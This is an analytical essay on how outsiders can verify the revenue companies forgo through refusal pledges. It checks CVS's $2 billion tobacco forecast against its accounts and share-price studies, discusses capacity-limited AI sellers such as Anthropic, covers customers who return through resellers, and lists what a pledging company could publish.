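The best evidence is a business that existed and then closed, as when Dick's took rifles off its shelves. Past sales give a baseline, and anyone can visit a shop to see that the product has gone. It is harder to check how much the business would have earned had it continued. Textron's orders for cluster bombs were already shrinking when it stopped making them, so past sales would exaggerate its loss. If the owner sells the business instead of closing it, as Hanwha did, the sale price offsets some of the lost revenue.

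Audited accounts sometimes reveal a lost customer. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue, though not necessarily to name it. Calder's customer was just above that threshold, so its disappearance would show up in the next annual report, but readers couldn't tell whether Calder or the customer had ended the relationship. Most refused customers are well below the threshold. The Pentagon's business, for example, was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue. In figures for a whole division, growth in other products can also hide the loss of one.

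When the customer is a government, outsiders can often look up its contracts, as Human Rights Watch did to identify suppliers of landmine parts. These records can show that a company was selling, and sometimes who replaced it. But they often give a contract's maximum value, and an agreement worth "up to" $200 million may lead to $20 million of orders or none. Past payments are a safer baseline for estimating the revenue given up. Classified work and sales through subcontractors may not appear in the records at all.

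Sworn statements are useful because lying in them is a crime and the other side can challenge them, but an oath adds much more weight to a statement about past payments than to a forecast. A company that is suing usually gains by making its loss look large, and forecasts give it room to do so. Anthropic's highest estimate of its lost revenue in 2026 allowed for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban in the broadest way, according to The Standard. Outsiders can't check those probabilities, and the estimate depends heavily on them. If customers worth $4 billion would leave under the broadest interpretation, a 10% chance of it means an expected loss of $400 million, and a 50% chance means $2 billion.

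A rival's gain, such as OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, is good evidence that demand was real but a poor measure of how much Anthropic lost. A rival that accepts broader terms may get a bigger contract than the company that refused them could have had.

Outsiders can estimate a pledge's net cost from the company's share price. In an event study, researchers compare the share's movement around the announcement with the movement they would have expected from the rest of the market. The difference reflects investors' view of all the pledge's effects, including goodwill, so it can't isolate lost revenue. The method also can't detect small refusals, because a share can easily move by 1% on an ordinary day, which would hide a refusal that costs 0.1% of the company's value.

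Comparing shops or companies can work better, provided they are similar. If sales fall by 5% in shops that drop a product and by 1% in shops that keep it, removing the product probably caused about four percentage points of the fall. But companies rarely choose the shops at random. Dick's first removed hunting goods from 10 stores where they were selling poorly, so those stores' results would understate the loss at a typical store.

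Researchers can also pose as customers the company says it refuses and try to buy. A successful purchase proves that the company isn't fully applying its rule. A failed purchase is only weak evidence that it is. If 5% of a chain's shops still sold a product the chain had banned, attempts at 20 randomly chosen shops would miss all of those shops 36% of the time. Ruling out a 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence would take 59 attempts, all of them failed. Even then, the test wouldn't show how much revenue the chain gave up.

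A company's own estimate of the revenue it gave up is the weakest evidence on its own, even though the company knows most about its customers. The estimate deserves more trust if the company published it before the refusal took effect, explained what it covered and put it in a filing that investors could sue over. Outsiders can then compare the estimate with the company's later accounts.

### Checking CVS's $2 billion

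CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco allows this comparison. In *Form 8-K Project Better Health* (2014), filed under its old name, CVS Caremark, the company told investors that it expected to lose $2 billion in yearly revenue "from the tobacco shopper", including about $500 million from other purchases. Later accounts often attributed the whole $2 billion to tobacco. Fortune (2015), for example, wrote that tobacco had brought in some $2 billion in sales each year, a third more than the roughly $1.5 billion implied by the filing.

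CVS didn't report tobacco sales separately. The nearest category in its 2015 annual report is "general merchandise and other", which fell by about $1.2 billion, from $9.6 billion in 2013 to $8.4 billion in 2015. That figure mixes the loss of tobacco with changes in sales of everything else in the category. The category's share of the retail division's revenue fell from 14.6% to 11.7%. Applying that 2.9-point drop to the division's 2015 revenue of $72 billion gives $2.1 billion, which is in line with the forecast but overstates the decline, because CVS bought a company that supplies drugs to care homes that year, which made everything except drugs a smaller share of the total.

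Sales at established stores are a better guide. According to CVS Health's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, these stores' non-prescription sales fell by 4.0% in 2014. The company calculated that excluding tobacco and the purchases that went with it from both years would have improved the result by about 3.5 percentage points. The stores' non-prescription sales were about $20 billion in 2013, so 3.5 points equal about $0.7 billion. That covers only part of the loss, because the company sold cigarettes until early September.

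The rest of the loss appeared the following year. CVS Health (2016) reported a fall of 5.0% in 2015, and said the result would have been about 5.2 points better if the 2014 figures had excluded tobacco and the associated purchases. That implies a further loss of about $1.0 billion. Together, the two years suggest that CVS had been getting about $1.7 billion a year from these sales, 15% less than the loss it had forecast.

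Some of the difference may come from rounding, or from newer stores that the calculation leaves out. Tobacco sales may also have been falling already. The Robin Report's *CVS* reports that many people in the industry believed they were. The $1.0 billion that CVS took in during the first eight months of 2014 works out to $1.5 billion a year, which is lower than in 2013. But the pledge may have caused part of that decline, if some smokers went elsewhere after the February announcement. All these figures also rely on CVS's own estimate of what else smokers bought because they came in for cigarettes.

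The lost profit was much smaller than the lost revenue. CVS forecast that it would lose 17 cents of profit a share, which comes to about $200 million after tax, or $330 million before tax. That is a margin of about 16% on $2 billion of sales. CVS said that removing tobacco had helped raise the retail division's gross margin, so tobacco must have been less profitable than average. Using the division's 31% gross margin would therefore overstate the lost profit, at more than $600 million. At 16%, the $1.7 billion of sales implied by the accounts would have earned about $280 million a year before tax.

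What CVS gained in return is the hardest part to check. The notice did not describe the opportunities that CVS expected to offset the loss. They reduce the net cost only if CVS had to stop selling cigarettes to get them, such as a contract with a health insurer that wanted a tobacco-free pharmacy. The net cost could therefore have been anywhere from about $280 million a year to zero or less. The retail division's operating profit rose by 8% in 2014, but this doesn't narrow the range, because CVS attributed its higher gross profit mainly to generic drugs, higher sales and better purchasing terms.

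### What CVS's share price can add

Studies of CVS's share price reached conflicting results. *The Share Price Effect of CVS Health's Announcement to Stop Selling Tobacco* (Andersen and Bauhoff, 2017) compared CVS with a weighted mix of other large companies, a method known as synthetic control. It found that CVS's shares fell in the short term and those of close competitors rose, as one would expect if investors thought smokers would shop elsewhere. *On business short-termism* (Gooding and Stephenson, 2018) found a fall of about one percentage point on the day of the announcement. But a year later, CVS's shares had risen about twice as much as its competitors'.

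But Liu, Li and Opara (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility and strategic company behaviour*, found that CVS's shares did unusually well around the announcement, and even better around 1 October 2014, which they treated as the date CVS stopped selling tobacco. CVS had stopped four weeks earlier, so the October gain probably had another cause. Researchers can get opposite answers from the same announcement if they choose different comparison companies or days.

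The one-point fall is also hard to interpret. CVS was worth roughly $80 billion, so the fall amounted to about $800 million. Losing $200 million a year after tax forever would reduce its value by about $2 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Investors may have believed CVS would make up more than half the loss, or the shares may have moved for some other reason that day. The rise over the following year is weaker evidence, because it also reflects a year of other news about CVS.

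### Where the smokers went

CVS lost the same revenue whether a smoker quit or bought cigarettes at another store. But the difference matters for estimating what CVS would have sold if it had kept selling cigarettes, because customers who kept buying elsewhere could have kept buying at CVS. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, used data from households that scan everything they buy. They identified 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco and followed them for a year.

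Of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31% went at least six months without buying any, compared with 19% of households that had never bought them there. After adjusting for differences such as income and past cigarette purchases, Polinski and colleagues estimated that the CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop, with a margin of error from 6% to 81%.

Another 453 households had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere, and they were no more likely to stop buying them than households that never used CVS. They had bought about three-quarters of the cigarettes that the studied households got from CVS, so most of the sales CVS gave up probably moved to other shops. Analysts had expected this, and CSP Daily News quoted one who thought convenience stores would benefit most.

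Polinski and colleagues also compared total cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had a large market share with sales in three states where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a fall of about 1%. That looks too large, because only about half of CVS's stores were in those states. If CVS sold $1.5 billion of tobacco a year, all of it cigarettes at $6 a pack, it would have sold only about 85 million packs there in eight months. The estimate implies that smokers bought none of those packs elsewhere and also bought fewer packs from CVS's rivals.

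How Polinski and colleagues added up the packs may explain this. Their statistical model allowed for an immediate change when CVS removed cigarettes and a gradual change afterwards. The immediate change was an increase of 0.52 packs per smoker per month. Because that could have been chance, they left it out and counted only the gradual fall, which came to 5.3 packs per smoker. Including both would have made the fall about 1.2 packs per smoker, or roughly 21 million packs in total. That would be about a quarter of what CVS had been selling in those states, which fits the household data better.

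CVS paid for the study and employed all six researchers, so it had an interest in finding a large benefit to health. But even if the 1% fall is accurate, nearly all the demand for cigarettes remained. CVS could therefore have kept selling them, which supports the estimate of forgone revenue.

### Sellers that are short of capacity

A pharmacy can nearly always sell one more packet of cigarettes, but an AI company may not have the computing power to serve one more customer. Suppose such a company is using all its chips and refuses a customer who would have paid $100 million a year. If customers on a waiting list take over the freed chips after a month at the same price, the company loses one month's revenue, about $8 million. It could gain if prices have risen since the refused customer signed its contract. At prices 20% higher, the freed chips would bring in $120 million a year. The Decoder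 relays a report that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025.

Anthropic seems to have been in this position soon after it refused the Pentagon's terms. By April 2026 it didn't have enough servers to meet demand, and paying customers faced usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would rent all the computing power of a data centre built by its competitor xAI and was raising customers' usage limits. If Anthropic could sell other customers the computing power the government had been using, losing the government's contracts would have cost it less than they were worth.

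But not every new use of computing power brings in new revenue. Many of the customers whose limits Anthropic raised pay a fixed monthly fee, so they pay no more when they use Claude more. Raising their limits helps Anthropic only if it attracts new subscribers or keeps existing ones, and some users had been saying they were cancelling. A shortage of computing power in spring 2026 is also weak evidence that there was one in September 2025, when Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies.

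Over several years, a company can adjust its capacity to the customers it expects. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that planned to serve Chinese-owned customers might order more computing power, so refusing them could eventually make it smaller. That effect could take a long time to appear if chips stay scarce, and Bank of America analysts cited by The Decoder expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2029. To judge what a refusal cost, outsiders therefore need to know how much of the company's capacity was in use at the time and whether other customers were waiting for it.

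### Customers who return by another route

A refused customer may also keep buying indirectly. Suppose the customer that used to pay Calder $100 million a year now buys $60 million of Calder's software from a reseller, which keeps 15%. Calder still receives $51 million, so it gave up only $49 million. Calder records no sales to the customer and higher sales to the reseller, and it may honestly believe it gave up the full $100 million. CVS, by contrast, received nothing when its customers bought cigarettes elsewhere.

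The customer could instead buy through a subsidiary with a different name, or its employees could open accounts using false details. Calder would need to check who owns its customers, require resellers to report the final buyers, and look for accounts that share payment details or IP addresses. These checks cost money, and Calder loses a sale each time one catches a buyer. An opportunistic company would therefore prefer not to check thoroughly, particularly if it had promised only not to sell "knowingly", as Motorola did with its mine parts.

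A high number of closed accounts could mean either good enforcement or widespread evasion. Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many forbidden accounts remain undetected. Suppose Calder finds 200 forbidden accounts by checking payment details and 150 by checking internet addresses, with 60 on both lists. The payment search found 60 of the 150 accounts on the address list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all forbidden accounts, there are about 500 in total, and since the two searches found 290, about 210 remain. The true number is probably higher, because people who hide their payment details well are likely to hide their location well too.

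### What a pledger could publish

A company that wants to be believed can make most of these checks much easier. As a baseline, Calder could publish its sales to the refused customer in each of the past three years and its last forecast from before it considered the pledge. A forecast made for ordinary budgeting is more trustworthy than one made for a press release. Calder could also publish how much of its capacity was in use, to help readers judge how easily it could replace the lost sales.

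The pledger would also need to publish its exact rule for refusing sales, including what share of ownership bars a company from buying, whether the rule covers resellers, and what happens to existing contracts. IBM's promise about "general-purpose" facial recognition left room for argument because IBM had not defined the term.

An outside auditor could then confirm the baseline from invoices, check that the forecast is as old as Calder says, and test each year whether any sales broke the rule. The auditor couldn't confirm what the customer would have bought, so the statement should keep verified past sales separate from estimated losses. Calder would choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. The soy traders reduced this problem by sharing the monitoring with environmental groups and government agencies.

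Finally, Calder could publish a list of every later exception to the pledge, with the date, value and reason. If Calder sold the customer $5 million of urgent security software, outsiders could judge whether that was reasonable. The list would also make it harder for Calder to weaken the pledge gradually without anyone noticing.

Companies have good reasons to object to disclosing some of this information. A contract may forbid Calder to reveal what a customer paid, and competitors could use the figures to set their own prices. Explaining in detail how Calder detects false accounts would help people avoid detection. Some government work is classified, and a customer that Calder publicly describes as dangerous might sue.

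Calder could meet most of these objections by publishing less and showing the auditor more. It could publish sales in broad bands, such as $50 million to $150 million, after a year's delay, and keep its detection methods confidential. It could also combine the figures for several refused customers, although that doesn't work if there is only one. Combining figures can also leave gaps in the data. The firm that supplied Polinski and colleagues with sales data releases figures only where they cover more than two retailers, so the state comparison could draw on only 26 states.

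No company discussed here is known to have published all four items. The table shows how far outsiders can check the main cases without them.

| Case | Best available check | Main doubt | Was revenue given up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS, tobacco | Accounts before and after the sales stopped | Which later gains the pledge caused | Yes, about $1.7 billion a year at first |
| Dick's, rifles | A visible end to existing sales | What else lost customers would have bought | Yes, but estimates differ twofold |
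| Landmine parts | Contract records | The Pentagon stopped ordering | Very little |
| Hanwha, cluster munitions | The price of the business it sold | Whether selling to staff lowered the price | Yes, but little for its size |
| Google, Project Maven | Leaked sales forecasts and a rival's later contract | Whether Google would have won the later work | Yes, but little for its size |
| Soy traders | Satellite maps of soy fields | How easily they bought other soy | Probably little |
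| Exits from Russia | Official registers of completed sales | Sanctions, seizures and rights to buy back | Often, for an uncertain period |
| Anthropic, Chinese-owned customers | The company's own estimates | The baseline, spare capacity and indirect sales | Probably, but the amount is unverified |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Sworn estimates and rivals' agreements | Future contracts and reuse of computing power | Yes, but the amount is uncertain |
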